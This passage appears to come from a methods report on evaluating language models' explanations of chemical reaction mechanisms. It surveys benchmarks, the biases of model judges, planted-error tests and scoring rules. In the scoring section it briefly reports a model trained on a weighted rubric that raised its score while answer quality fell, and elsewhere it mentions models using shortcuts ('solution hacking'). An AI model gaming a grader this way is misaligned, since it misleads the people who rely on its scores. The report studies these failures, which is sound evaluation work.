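Much of the remainder may come from the strictness of the checks. The template requires the canonical SMILES of both molecules, and each string must match RDKit's exactly. RDKit's canonical form of ethyl acetate is `CCOC(C)=O`, so a model that wrote `CC(=O)OCC` would have the right molecule and still fail. Reproducing RDKit's spelling of a large molecule means carrying out its ordering procedure by hand, which few chemists could do. Correcting the spelling would not change the model's argument, so by the test used for other errors the explanation would be sound. The template also requires each molecule's formula, and a wrong formula is a more serious mistake, but the overall pass rate does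 not distinguish the two errors.

Other results suggest a problem with the criterion itself. On four subtasks, no response from any of the eight models passed all the reference checks. One of these subtasks asks for the product of the next elementary step in a mechanism. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 55% of these questions correctly, and 55% of its responses passed every rule check, but none passed all the reference checks. Together, the eight models gave about 550 correct answers to these questions. It is more likely that at least one field requires a value or wording that models cannot anticipate than that every one of those answers rested on bad chemistry.

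The expert audit could easily have missed this. The benchmark has 31 subtasks, so the 300 traces average about ten each, and overall agreement could be good even if the criterion were broken in a few subtasks. An evaluator who finds a pass rate of zero should read some of the failed responses before reporting the rate as a result about the models.

The gap is much smaller in the subtask closest to judging mechanisms, where the model chooses a reaction's mechanism from a list and gives steps that rule out the other options. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose correctly in 77.0% of responses and passed all the reference checks in 75.5%, so at least 1.5% of its responses had a correct answer but failed a check. GLM-5.1 chose correctly in 68.5% and passed all the checks in 45.5%, so its minimum is 23%. These are minimums because a response can pass the checks with a wrong answer. When working backwards from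 a product, for example, DeepSeek-V3.2 passed the checks in 5.5% of responses but answered only 2.0% correctly.

### Partial credit in oMeBench

Failing a whole mechanism for one bad step discards a lot of information. *oMeBench* gives credit for the parts that match the reference. Its main test set has 196 reactions, with 858 steps in total. The prompt supplies the reactants, products and conditions, and the model lists the steps in between. For each step, the model gives a SMILES string for the resulting structure and one of 30 labels, such as "nucleophilic addition" or "leaving-group elimination".

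A program then lines up the model's steps with the reference steps. It uses the Needleman–Wunsch algorithm, which biologists use to compare DNA or protein sequences. The algorithm keeps the steps in order but can leave a step on either side unpaired, and it picks the arrangement that earns the most credit. If a model inserts an extra step after the first one, the later steps can still line up with the matching reference steps.

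Each reference step has a weight that depends on its type, with small adjustments for its difficulty and position. By the published factors, the three steps of A come out as follows:

- Hydroxide's addition to the carbonyl carbon gets 2.0 points, plus 0.2 because it forms a key bond, which makes 2.2.
- The departure of ethoxide gets 2.0 × 1.1, which is also 2.2.
- The proton transfer gets 1.0 × 0.9, and another factor of 0.9 for being the last step, which makes 0.81.

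Dividing by the sum, 5.21, gives weights of 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16. A mechanism that stops before the proton transfer, as D does, would therefore keep 84% of the credit.

The total score counts a step only if its label and structure both match the reference exactly. The partial score still requires the right label but gives some credit for a similar structure:

Total score = sum of the weights of steps with the right label and the right structure

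Partial score = sum of (weight × similarity) over steps with the right label and a similarity of at least 0.60

The similarity runs from 0 to 1 and depends on how many small structural fragments the two molecules share. Suppose a model writes the tetrahedral intermediate with an extra hydrogen, and the similarity between this structure and the correct one is 0.7. The next step is right. The last step has the right structure, but the model labels it "nucleophilic substitution".

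| Reference step | Weight | Response | Total credit | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition of hydroxide | 0.42 | Right label, similar structure | 0 | 0.30 |
| Departure of ethoxide | 0.42 | Right label and structure | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Proton transfer | 0.16 | Wrong label, right structure | 0 | 0 |
| **Score** | 1.00 | | **0.42** | **0.72** |

B would score zero on both measures because its only step is labelled a nucleophilic substitution, which the reference doesn't contain. It would get no credit for ending with the right molecules. C's score depends on its label for the first step, the only field in which its error could appear. C scores 100% if it writes "nucleophilic addition", as a model that had memorised the name of the reaction would, but loses 42 points if it writes "electrophilic addition" to fit its claim that hydroxide is short of electrons.

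The program also barely penalizes invented steps. It gives credit for matching reference steps and deducts only a millionth of a point for an extra step, to break ties between otherwise equal ways of pairing the steps. This lets a model write out a harmless additional proton transfer without losing marks. But a response that adds a false detour to A's mechanism would also keep full marks, as long as its other steps still match.

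The table shows results for four leading models from early 2026. The last column gives the total score when the prompt also included three worked mechanisms for similar reactions.

| Model | Total score | Partial score | Total score with three examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 47.6 | 51.3 | 69.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 42.6 | 48.2 | 65.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 41.4 | 45.2 | 62.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 29.1 | 33.6 | 55.1 |

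Between 94% and 99% of the structures these models wrote without the three examples were valid, so a validity check alone would have found very few errors. Scores also fell on harder reactions, with Gemini's total score dropping from 71.5 on the easy ones to 32.6 on the hard ones. Models have improved fairly quickly, though. The best partial score among the older models that *oMeBench* lists was 37.9, for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

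The gains from worked examples are large, but they may not show better reasoning. The examples come from a training set that the researchers made by varying the side groups of reaction templates derived from the test reactions. They removed exact duplicates, but a retrieved example can still show the same named reaction on a slightly different molecule. A model could then copy the steps and labels and change only the side groups. Random examples produced only small and unstable gains, which fits this explanation.

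For the reference mechanisms, Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted the reactions from textbooks and databases, and experts then had to correct 189 of the 196 entries.

### Supplying the product in FukuyamaBench

FukuyamaBench takes its problems from a Japanese workbook of reaction mechanisms. *Learning Mechanistic Reasoning for Chemical Reactions with Large Language Models* turns the workbook's drawings into 319 problems with 1,997 steps. Set A covers fundamental reactions, Set B is roughly graduate level, and Set C comes from real research. Gemini 3 Pro helped extract the mechanisms, but it got only 173 of the 319 right even when given the printed solution, and experts corrected the rest.

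The benchmark has three tasks. In one, the model predicts the next intermediate from the current one. In another, it receives the starting materials and conditions and has to find both the intermediates and the product. In the pathway-only task, it also receives the product and has to find only the intermediates, so it earns no credit for naming the product. On the ethyl acetate question, B would offer only a direct jump from the starting materials to the product.

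| Model | Set | Intermediates and product | Intermediates only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | A | 22.3% | 44.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | B | 7.8% | 20.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | C | 1.0% | 4.5% |
| GPT-5 | A | 10.0% | 21.8% |
| GPT-5 | B | 4.3% | 4.6% |
| GPT-5 | C | 0.9% | 0.0% |

These figures are the shares of problems for which a model's whole pathway matched the reference on a single attempt. According to the paper's text, every model scored below 5% on Set B, but its tables give Gemini the higher figures shown here. Giving Gemini the product doubled its score on Set A, probably because knowing the product rules out many possible intermediates. Even with the right answer, Gemini failed to match the reference on more than half of the fundamental problems.

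That doesn't mean that more than half of its mechanisms were unsound, partly because chemists and models divide a mechanism into steps differently. The researchers reduced this problem by comparing pathways at checkpoints, such as where carbon forms or breaks a bond with oxygen, nitrogen or another carbon. They also merged consecutive proton transfers when the acidity didn't change. On the ethyl acetate question, it therefore shouldn't matter whether ethoxide or hydroxide takes the last proton from acetic acid.

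A mechanism can still fail this benchmark because of an extra step, even a true one. After the first stage of training, the researchers' own model got 59% of the checkpoints right but matched fewer complete pathways than before training, because it wrote too many intermediates. On *oMeBench*, by contrast, a mechanism with a false extra step can pass.

A chemically plausible route that forms different bonds from the reference will also fail the check, even if proton transfers are merged. Unless an expert has reviewed the failures for such routes, 44.9% is better read as the share of mechanisms that matched the workbook than as the share that were sound.

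Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 date from 2025, so current models probably do better. In *Learning Transferable Reaction Mechanisms from Visual Chemical Knowledge*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a small specialised model that works from drawings of molecules. Without being given the product, it found the complete pathway for 5.96% of FukuyamaBench problems, or 8.15% when it could consult a collection of 70,384 published mechanism figures. Gemini 3 Pro, a general-purpose model, did at least as well on the same task, averaging about 9% over the three sets.

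The same predictor got 93.9% of pathways right on new reactions from the collection it was trained on. On MechBench, a set of 2,184 mechanisms that Yuan and colleagues compiled from journal articles, it scored 1.56%, or 2.52% with the figures. A high score on familiar kinds of reaction is therefore little reason to use such a program to write reference mechanisms for unfamiliar ones.

### Following the atoms and the electrons

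A richer notation can expose errors that plain SMILES leaves out. For example, numbering the atoms makes it possible to track the oxygen from hydroxide, as the oxygen-18 label does in the experiment. If that oxygen has a number, the products of A and B have different strings, and a program can tell them apart without looking at the intermediates. This works only if the comparison uses the numbers. FukuyamaBench includes them in its references, but the program that scored the researchers' model during training removed them before scoring.

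Asking for atom numbers also makes lucky answers less likely. Bartmann and colleagues pair questions such as "How many branch points does this molecule have?" with a request for the atoms where they occur. A model can reach the right count by a shortcut, but naming the right atoms that way is much harder. A question about ethyl acetate could ask which numbered atom hydroxide bonds to. B would then give a wrong answer, but C would not.

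C's error shows only in a notation that includes the electrons. Neukomm, Jončev and Schwaller (2025), in *Teaching Language Models Mechanistic Explainability Through MechSMILES*, add the curved arrows that chemists draw to show where electron pairs go. They write an attack as an ordered pair of atoms, with the electron donor first. A's first step has one arrow from hydroxide's oxygen to the carbonyl carbon and another that moves a pair from the double bond onto the carbonyl oxygen. C would have to reverse the attack, with the carbonyl carbon as the donor.

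That carbon has no free pair of electrons to give. If C used the pair in the double bond instead, the total charge would still be −1, but the oxygen from hydroxide would have a charge of −2 and ten electrons around it, when oxygen can hold only eight. The software in this system works out the next structure from the arrows, so the result would not match the tetrahedral intermediate described in C.

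A mechanism can be wrong even if all its arrows are legal. In one example reaction, Neukomm and colleagues found more than 1,000 legal moves from the starting molecules, only a few of which made chemical sense. B's arrows are also legal, so the evaluator still needs a reference, but the comparison can now include the direction of each arrow.

Searching for arrows can also help find faulty references. The researchers trained models to find a mechanism that connects given reactants to a given product, and tested one on a published series of reactions. It failed on only one step. They traced the failure to a badly formed chemical name in the original patent, which had probably led other software to generate the wrong molecule. After they corrected the structure, the model found a simple mechanism.

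Quantum-chemical software can test a proposed step without a reference mechanism. *TSBench* (Xu and Zhu, 2026) asked seven models to build three-dimensional guesses at the transition state, the arrangement of atoms at the top of the energy barrier between reactants and products. The software refines each guess, then follows the path downhill in energy in both directions. A guess passes only if one direction leads to the specified reactants and the other to the specified products.

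The models succeeded in 50.4% of 546 trials in the first round, and in 66.8% after two rounds of feedback. No model got above 53% on the most complex reactions. Of the 181 trials that never succeeded, 131 ended with a path to the wrong molecules. In many failed attempts, the model built something that looked like a transition state but belonged to a different reaction.

This is a stronger test than counting atoms, but B should pass it. Attack on the ethyl carbon is a real reaction step that leads to acetate and ethanol and has its own transition state. To reject B, a chemist would have to calculate both barriers, including the effect of the surrounding water, and show that attack on the carbonyl carbon has the lower one. C should also pass, because its atoms follow the same path as A's.

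To catch the reversed attack in C, an evaluator therefore has to ask for arrows or read the explanation. Arrows are easier to check automatically, but a model may draw them correctly from memory and still write that the carbonyl carbon attacks hydroxide, a statement that structural checks don't cover.

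## Using a language model to judge explanations

A language model can interpret a sentence such as "the carbonyl carbon attacks hydroxide", which a structural check cannot. It can also apply a rubric to far more responses than experts have time to grade. However, its mistakes are harder to predict than a program's, and it is more likely to accept a flawed explanation when the final answer is correct.

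### Why a correct answer makes judging harder

On ordinary questions, most correct answers come with sound explanations, so a correct answer is a useful clue that the reasoning is good. If 90 of 100 correct answers have sound explanations, a judge that relies only on this clue passes all 100 and is right 90% of the time. But it misses all 10 unsound explanations, which have no wrong answer to show that there is an error to find.

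In CALM, a 2025 benchmark of biases in model judges, "fallacy oversight" means that a judge ignores errors in the reasoning because the final result is correct. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, applied CALM's tests to 15 judges in October 2026. The fallacy test uses 500 mathematics and science questions. For each question, the judge compares two responses that reach the same correct answer, one clearer than the other. It compares them again after GPT-4-Turbo has replaced the reasoning in the clearer response with nonsense but kept its answer. A judge that reads the reasoning should now prefer the response that was not rewritten.

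The score is the share of verdicts that stay the same, minus the share that change by chance when the judge gets the same prompt twice. Gemini 3.8 Flash kept about 11% of its verdicts and changed about 1% by chance, so it missed about 10 flaws per 100.

| Judge | Flaws overlooked per 100 | Preferred the clearer response originally |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 35 | 86% |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 99% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 10 | 96% |
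| GPT-6.1 Sol | 7 | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5 | 97% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 4 | 97% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2 | 98% |

The other eight judges were typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer, such as "A is better" or "B is better", and write no text. They overlooked between 1 and 12 flaws per 100, with a median of 4, compared with 5 for the five language models from 2026. They also cost about one thirty-seventh as much.

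The measure slightly overstates the problem. A judge that initially preferred the less clear response is right to keep that verdict after the other response is ruined, but the score counts this as an overlooked flaw. GPT-6.1 Sol initially preferred the less clear response about 6% of the time, which could explain most of its 7 points.

A more important limitation is that the flaws are absurd. In one rewritten response, the price of a magazine depends on the number of unicorn horns in a fairy's tale. Response C, in which the carbonyl carbon attacks hydroxide, is much harder to catch because it reads like a textbook except for one reversed step. The test also lets the judge compare two responses, whereas someone grading explanations usually has to assess one at a time. The low scores show that current judges read the reasoning, but not that they would notice the error in C.

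### Explanations that are wrong on purpose

*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* comes closer to the grader's task because it pairs correct answers with deliberately false explanations. In the example given to the models, 2 + 2 is 4 because adding two and two gives five. Each model writes a response of this kind, then judges in a separate call whether it has a correct answer with incorrect or misleading reasoning. In another test, the model writes a correct answer with a correct explanation and must identify both as correct.

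Across ten models, the judges detected 79% of the wrong explanations and accepted 83% of the ones meant to be correct. Guessing would give 50% on either test.

| Model | Wrong explanations detected | Correct explanations accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 92% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 95% | 90% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 67% | 84% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62% | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 47% | 91% |

GPT-5 accepted most explanations of both kinds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did only slightly better than chance on both tests, so making it stricter or more lenient would not have helped much. A reader needs both columns to see this difference.

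The table is a poor guide to which model is the best judge, though. Each model judged its own writing, so GPT-4o may have scored 100% because its false explanations were crude, while GPT-5 may have written subtler ones. No expert checked that the explanations were wrong, and when a model had failed to write a false one, the test counted its correct "no" as a miss. The standard errors also imply that most of the rates are based on only 20 to 40 explanations.

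The models did worst on explanations that left out a key step, recognising only 46% of them. The instructions defined the gap as one that would prevent an expert from being sure of the answer, so many of these explanations, such as "It is 1/4 because it simplifies", should count as unsound.

### How a plausible explanation sways a judge

Two studies tested the opposite case, in which a wrong answer comes with a convincing explanation. They help show how much a judge relies on whether an explanation sounds right.

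*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models that can read images. Each model received an image, a question and a proposed answer, and had to judge whether the answer was correct. The main set had 84 correct and 96 incorrect answers. The researchers kept the answers fixed and varied only the explanations.

On average, the judges rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers when they saw no explanation, and 29.7% when they saw an ordinary explanation written to support the answer. Arguments that used persuasion techniques such as threats were no better at getting wrong answers accepted. Judges that had called a wrong answer "definitely incorrect" still accepted it more than a third of the time when it came with a plausible explanation.

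The rate at which the judges rejected correct answers also fell, from 23.3% to 12.6%. The judges had become more willing to accept any answer, but their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones had not clearly changed. The two effects nearly cancelled out, so overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points.

Explanations taken from a different question had the opposite effect and made the judges reject many more correct answers. The judges were therefore responding to the content, and specific support for the answer persuaded them. Response B offers such support by having hydroxide attack the ethyl carbon, which is the wrong mechanism here but still leads to acetate and ethanol. Cai and colleagues did not ask judges to grade explanations of correct answers, but the same tendency would make judges likely to accept B. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna were exceptions, and rejected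 more wrong answers when they saw an explanation.

Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, did a similar experiment with text. Judges saw either an answer alone or the answer with the long reasoning that had produced it, and had to say immediately whether they were certain it was correct. On factual questions answered by a small model, Qwen3-8B, the reasoning made weak judges more lenient and some strong ones stricter. Of these answers, 23.2% were correct. As a judge, Qwen3-8B accepted 57.8% without the reasoning and 88.0% with it, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's acceptance rate fell from 43.0% to 18.8%.

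Strong judges accepted a much larger share of wrong answers when the reasoning came from a better writer. DeepSeek-V3.1 got 46.4% of its answers right. GPT-4o accepted 52.8% of all its answers without the reasoning and 91.6% with it. Adding the reasoning raised the share of wrong answers that GPT-4o accepted from about 17% to about 87%, and the share that Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted from about 12% to about 63%. These judges could not work through the problem before giving a verdict, so judges that reason first may do better.

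Tu and colleagues also inserted four true but irrelevant statements, such as the length of the Earth's orbit, at the start of Qwen3-8B's reasoning. GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 48.6% to 18.4%. When all four statements were false, the rate was slightly higher, at 23.4%. The interruption evidently affected GPT-4o's judgments more than the truth of the statements did. A judge like this might reject a sound explanation because it contains a digression, and accept C because it flows well.

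### Flawed solutions in mathematics

In earlier work on mathematics, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested judges on naturally occurring errors. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* introduced a benchmark for detecting solutions with a correct answer but flawed reasoning. Human annotators looked for missing steps, logical errors, calculation errors and misunderstood concepts, and could ignore small errors that did not affect the answer. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-Math-72B struggled to identify the same flawed solutions, and GPT-4o's performance was also unsatisfactory.

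Wang and colleagues scored the judges by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged solutions that are really flawed) with recall (the share of flawed solutions that the judge flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Later judges have done much better at catching flaws. Measured against Mang and colleagues' annotators, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a recall of 97%, a precision of 76% and an F1 of 0.85. A judge that rejected everything would have an F1 of 0.52 on the same solutions. The two studies used different solutions, so comparing their results doesn't directly measure progress.

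A judge that works well in mathematics may not work well in chemistry. The judge that Ren and colleagues used to detect solution hacking had a recall of 61% overall but 44% in chemistry.

### Writing the judge's instructions

An evaluator can reduce a correct answer's influence on the judge by hiding the answer. A program compares the final answer with the key, and the judge sees only the explanation, without the key or the line that states the answer. There is little evidence that this helps. Ling and colleagues found that knowing the correct answer makes little difference to how well a model finds faulty steps, which also suggests that hiding it does little harm. The blinding may be no more complete than it is with human graders.

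However, the judge should have the reference mechanism and its accepted alternatives. Without them, a judge that treats B's mechanism as correct will pass B. Tu and colleagues argue that a model that can't tell whether an answer is correct is unlikely to judge the reasoning reliably, because reasoning can go wrong in more places.

Asking the judge to solve the problem itself before judging takes fewer resources but is less reliable. Cai and colleagues found that this made judges reject wrong answers with persuasive explanations 13% more often on average, and that telling them to decide conservatively made them do so 25% more often. These are relative increases, and the effects varied a lot between models. The conservative instruction raised the rejection rate by 22.7 percentage points for one model and lowered it by 1.0 for another.

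Grading one rubric item at a time narrows the judge's question only if the item is specific. Lukassen and colleagues split the overall verdict of typed decision models into six questions about general qualities such as accuracy and depth, then averaged the results. This did not reliably reduce the models' bias. For one model, Clef, the average drop in the ruined response's probability shrank from 0.93 to 0.67. Averaging lets good marks for style or detail offset a low mark for false reasoning. This is less likely when the question is specific, such as which atom attacks, and an essential item should never be averaged with the others.

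Like a human grader, the judge should also copy out the words on which it bases each verdict. For item 2 of the ethyl acetate rubric, the instructions might read:

> The explanation should say that hydroxide attacks the carbonyl carbon. Also accept an attack by water that has lost a proton to hydroxide. Copy the words in the explanation that say what attacks what. Then write "pass", "fail" or "unclear".

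A program can confirm that the copied words appear in the response, and an expert can check the verdict in seconds. For item 6, which covers unexpected false claims, the judge should quote the faulty step and explain the error. The evaluator shouldn't score the judge on whether it picks the same first faulty step as an expert, because human annotators often disagree about which step that is.

Typed decision models are cheap enough to grade items 1 to 5 in bulk, but they can't supply quotations, and item 6 still needs a judge that can write. At the median prices in Lukassen and colleagues' study, grading MedChemBench's 60,390 responses on six items each would cost about $15 with a typed decision model and $540 with a language model from 2026. Longer prompts would cost more.

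A model shouldn't judge its own output, although the evidence that this does harm is mixed. In Tu and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-8B accepted about 61% of its own answers to factual questions when it judged them immediately after writing them, and about 62% when it acted as an outside judge that could see the reasoning. Seeing the reasoning seemed to matter more than whose answer it was. But a model that gives B's mechanism because it treats that mechanism as true is unlikely to reject it later. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* found that models whose judgements agreed more with their own earlier output tended to repeat more of the medical mistakes that clinicians had identified. This is a correlation across a few models, but it is a good reason not to treat self-agreement as a sign of accuracy.

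The rule should also cover models closely related to the one being judged. Two of the typed decision models, Perplexity Decider and Clef, are built on Qwen3.8-27B, so neither would be an independent judge of that model. Unrelated judges share weaknesses too. Lukassen and colleagues found that misleading changes to a prompt tended to reverse the verdicts of typed decision models and language models in the same cases, so three judges that agree may all be making the same mistake.

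The evaluator should remove distracting formatting and check how tone affects the judge's choices. When GPT-4-Turbo rewrote the better of two responses in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, the median language-model judge from 2026 chose it only 30% of the time, down from 97%. The rewriting may also have made the responses less clear, so tone may not explain the whole drop.

### Testing the judge before use

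Planted errors can test a model judge as well as human graders. The evaluator starts from explanations that experts have already found sound:

1. Collect sound explanations from several models, on questions that nobody used when writing the judge's instructions.
2. Choose half of them at random and reverse or replace one essential step in each. Keep the final answer, and adjust the later steps so that the explanation still reads smoothly.
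3. Make a harmless change of similar size to each of the others.
4. Have an expert grade them all without knowing which ones contain a planted error. Discard any altered explanation that is still sound and any supposedly sound one that isn't.
5. Run the judge with its final instructions, and count the unsound explanations it passes (misses) separately from the sound ones it fails (false alarms).

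Response A, the sound account of the ethyl acetate reaction, could produce all of these test cases:

| Change to A | Type | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The carbonyl carbon attacks hydroxide (response C) | Inverted | Unsound |
| Hydroxide attacks the ethyl carbon and displaces acetate (response B) | Misassigned | Unsound |
| The intermediate loses a positively charged ethyl group, which hydroxide then captures | Invented | Unsound |
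| Hydroxide, not ethoxide, takes the last proton | Harmless | Sound |

The evaluator should count the judge's misses separately for each type of error, because a judge with a reference may catch every type B error and still pass most type C errors.

Suppose the test has 50 unsound and 50 sound explanations. The judge passes 10 of the unsound ones and fails 5 of the sound ones, so its miss rate is 20% and its false-alarm rate is 10%. With so few cases, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, about 11% to 33% for misses and 4% to 21% for false alarms.

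The judge's accuracy in this test is 85%, but that figure is a poor guide to its performance on real responses, where unsound explanations may be much rarer. If 50 of 1,000 correct answers have unsound explanations, the judge will flag 40 of those explanations and 95 of the 950 sound ones. It will therefore flag 13.5% of the explanations when only 5% are unsound, and about seven in ten of its flags will be wrong. An evaluator who knows both error rates can correct the total but can't tell which flags are wrong.

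The two error rates also show which responses experts still need to review. If a judge misses very little, experts can review only the responses it fails. With a judge like the Gemini 2.5 Pro one used by Mang and colleagues, they would read fewer than half of the solutions. If a judge misses a lot, experts also need to check a random sample of the responses it passes.

The evaluator should run the judge twice on each explanation to see how often its verdict changes. The 2026 language models in Lukassen and colleagues' study repeated between 91% and 98% of their verdicts on general questions. The evaluator should run this test again whenever the judge's version or instructions change.

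### Why planted errors may be easier to spot

GPT-4o missed only about 1 in 100 of the absurd rewrites and detected all of the deliberately wrong explanations it had written itself. But it did poorly on the natural errors in Wang and colleagues' benchmark. The comparison is rough because the questions and tasks differed, but it suggests that a judge can do very well on planted errors and still miss many natural ones.

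Editing can leave traces. If someone changes A so that hydroxide attacks the ethyl carbon but forgets to remove the tetrahedral intermediate, the explanation contradicts itself, and the judge can fail it without identifying which carbon hydroxide attacks. A sudden change of style can also reveal the edit, just as irrelevant facts led GPT-4o to treat explanations as suspect even when the facts were true. The sound explanations therefore need harmless edits too, so that a judge that reacts to editing instead of chemistry produces false alarms.

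Natural errors can also be mistakes that the judge would make. An expert who plants an error chooses something known to be false, but a model's own error is usually a statement it treats as correct, and a judge trained on similar text may do the same. Lukassen and colleagues cite a study of rubric grading by Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) that suggests models share errors in this way. In the cases where Jev, a typed decision model, was most confidently wrong, about 96% of the language models' verdicts made the same mistake.

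The miss rate measured on planted errors is therefore probably too low. To get a more realistic figure, the evaluator can add unsound explanations that experts found in real responses with correct answers, and report the judge's misses on those separately. Experts have to find these without the judge's help, because a set drawn only from explanations the judge flagged would contain none of the errors it misses.

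## Turning the grades into a score

Each response to the ethyl acetate question has one grade for its products and six for its explanation. To combine these into a single score, an evaluator has to decide how much credit to give a correct answer with an unsound explanation.

Suppose the right products earn 4 marks and each rubric item earns 1. Response A, which explains the reaction correctly, scores 10. C, in which the carbonyl carbon attacks hydroxide, scores 7, with 4 marks for the products and 3 for the items. B and D both score 5. B has the right products but passes only one item, because its hydroxide attacks the wrong carbon. D passes five items but stops before the last proton transfer, so its products are wrong.

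A reader who sees only "5 out of 10" can't tell which of these happened. C also scores higher than D, although C's explanation is unsound and D's is sound. Changing the weights doesn't solve the problem. B scores higher than D if the answer is worth more than 4 marks, and C scores higher than D if it is worth more than 2.

### Four ways to score a response

The table shows the four responses under different scoring rules. In the gated column, a response that fails an essential item gets no credit.

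| Response | Answer only | Additive | Gated | Two separate scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 10 | Right answer, sound |
| B | 10 | 5 | 0 | Right answer, unsound |
| C | 10 | 7 | 0 | Right answer, unsound |
| D | 0 | 5 | 5 | Wrong answer, sound |

Answer-only scoring does not distinguish between A, B and C. It is good enough when nobody relies on the explanation, for example when a program proposes products that a chemist will test in the laboratory.

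Additive scoring gives useful feedback during development because each lost mark points to something the model could fix. But marks for easy items can make up for missing an essential one, and a model trained on the total can learn to exploit this. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a small model trained on a weighted sum of medical criteria. Its score on that kind of rubric rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while its score on separate physician-written criteria, which test whether the response gets the decision right, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In tests on answers from before the training, deleting the key recommendation lowered the reward by only 0.9 points, while naming one more concrete item raised it by 7.3, which explains the drop. When the researchers grouped the same criteria and gave credit for a group only if the answer met every criterion in it, the model recovered about a third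 of the loss.

*From Structure to Validity* (2026) found no consistent benefit from changing the weights or arranging the criteria in a hierarchy, which is a good reason to spend more time writing the items than adjusting their weights. This finding is not evidence against gates, which prevent a response from making up for an essential failure.

Gated scoring suits decisions about whether people can rely on an explanation, such as choosing answers for a textbook. D keeps its 5 marks because it passes both essential items. An evaluator who wants to give credit only when the answer is right and the explanation is sound must make the answer a gate too, which reduces D to 0.

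A less strict version caps the score instead. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of programming tasks, has both gates and "blockers", which limit a failing response to, for example, 60% of the credit. A 60% cap would change little on the ethyl acetate question. C would drop from 7 to 6 and still beat D, and B would stay at 5.

Gates hide how close a response came to passing. C needs only one reversal corrected, but it gets the same zero as B. Gates also magnify grading mistakes. If a grader wrongly fails each of two essential items 5% of the time, nearly 10% of sound explanations will score zero.

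Keeping two scores avoids most of these problems and is the best choice for research. *Does Accuracy Equal Evidence?* (2026) uses one label for the final answer and another for the reasoning. The second score still needs a clear meaning. *LogiNumSynth* (2025), a set of logic and arithmetic problems, scores the process as a fraction. One response got 1 for its answer and 0.6 for its process because the model had miscalculated 25,913 as 26,047. But the next step took the smaller of a large positive number and −69, so the mistake could not affect the answer. The explanation would count as sound here, but a reader couldn't tell that from a score of 0.6.

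Averaging the two scores separately also loses information. If a model gets 75% of its answers right and 75% of its explanations are sound, the share of responses with both a right answer and a sound explanation could be anywhere from 50% to 75%. The evaluator should therefore publish the number of responses in each of the four combinations of right or wrong answer and sound or unsound explanation.

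### Two rates that can move in opposite directions

Two rates summarise those counts:

Unsound-when-correct rate = correct answers with an unsound explanation / all correct answers

Sound accuracy = correct answers with a sound explanation / all questions

They are linked by the ordinary accuracy:

Sound accuracy = accuracy × (1 − unsound-when-correct rate)

A reader who already knows that an answer is right can use the unsound-when-correct rate to judge how far to trust its explanation. Sound accuracy is for evaluators who want to measure how often the model gives both a correct answer and a sound explanation. A model can lower its unsound-when-correct rate by answering fewer questions, which may also lower its sound accuracy, so a lower rate isn't necessarily an improvement.

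This happened in an experiment by Ren and colleagues, who told three models not to guess or search for answers and let them decline any question they couldn't solve rigorously. With the strictest instructions, the models declined 22.5% of the questions, and their accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%. The share of all questions answered correctly without a shortcut fell from 34.7% to 31.3%. Dividing these figures shows that shortcuts accounted for about 16% of the correct answers before and 6% after. The correct answers became more trustworthy, but there were fewer good solutions. Ren and colleagues counted shortcuts, not unsound explanations, but the arithmetic is the same.

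### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

If a model judge did the grading, its misses and false alarms distort both rates, but an evaluator who has measured those errors can correct for them. The numbers in the following example are invented.

Suppose a model answers 200 questions and gets 150 right, a raw accuracy of 75%. The judge from the previous section's example flags 45 of the 150 explanations for those right answers as unsound, or 30%. In testing, that judge flagged 40 of 50 unsound explanations (a sensitivity of 0.80) and passed 45 of 50 sound ones (a specificity of 0.90).

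The flagged explanations are a mixture of correct flags and false alarms:

Flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

True rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

True rate = (0.30 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.20 / 0.70 = 28.6%

About 43 of the 150 explanations are unsound. The judge correctly flagged 34 of them, missed 9, and wrongly flagged 11 sound explanations. Sound accuracy is 0.75 × (1 − 0.286), or 53.6%.

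This formula comes from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on screening tests for disease. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* and show that the direction of the error depends on the true rate. For the judge in the example, misses and false alarms cancel out when a third of the explanations are unsound. That is close to the true rate here, so the correction is small. The corrected rate would be 14.3% if the judge had flagged 20% of the explanations, and 71.4% if it had flagged 60%.

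A judge that misses many errors can still overstate how common they are. Ren and colleagues describe all their shortcut rates as lower bounds because their judge's miss rate (39%) was higher than its false-alarm rate (17%). But with those error rates, the flagged rate is too low only when the true rate is above about 30%. They report a rate of 11.0% for the correct answers of one model, Kimi K3, though the judge should have flagged about 17% even if none of those answers used a shortcut.

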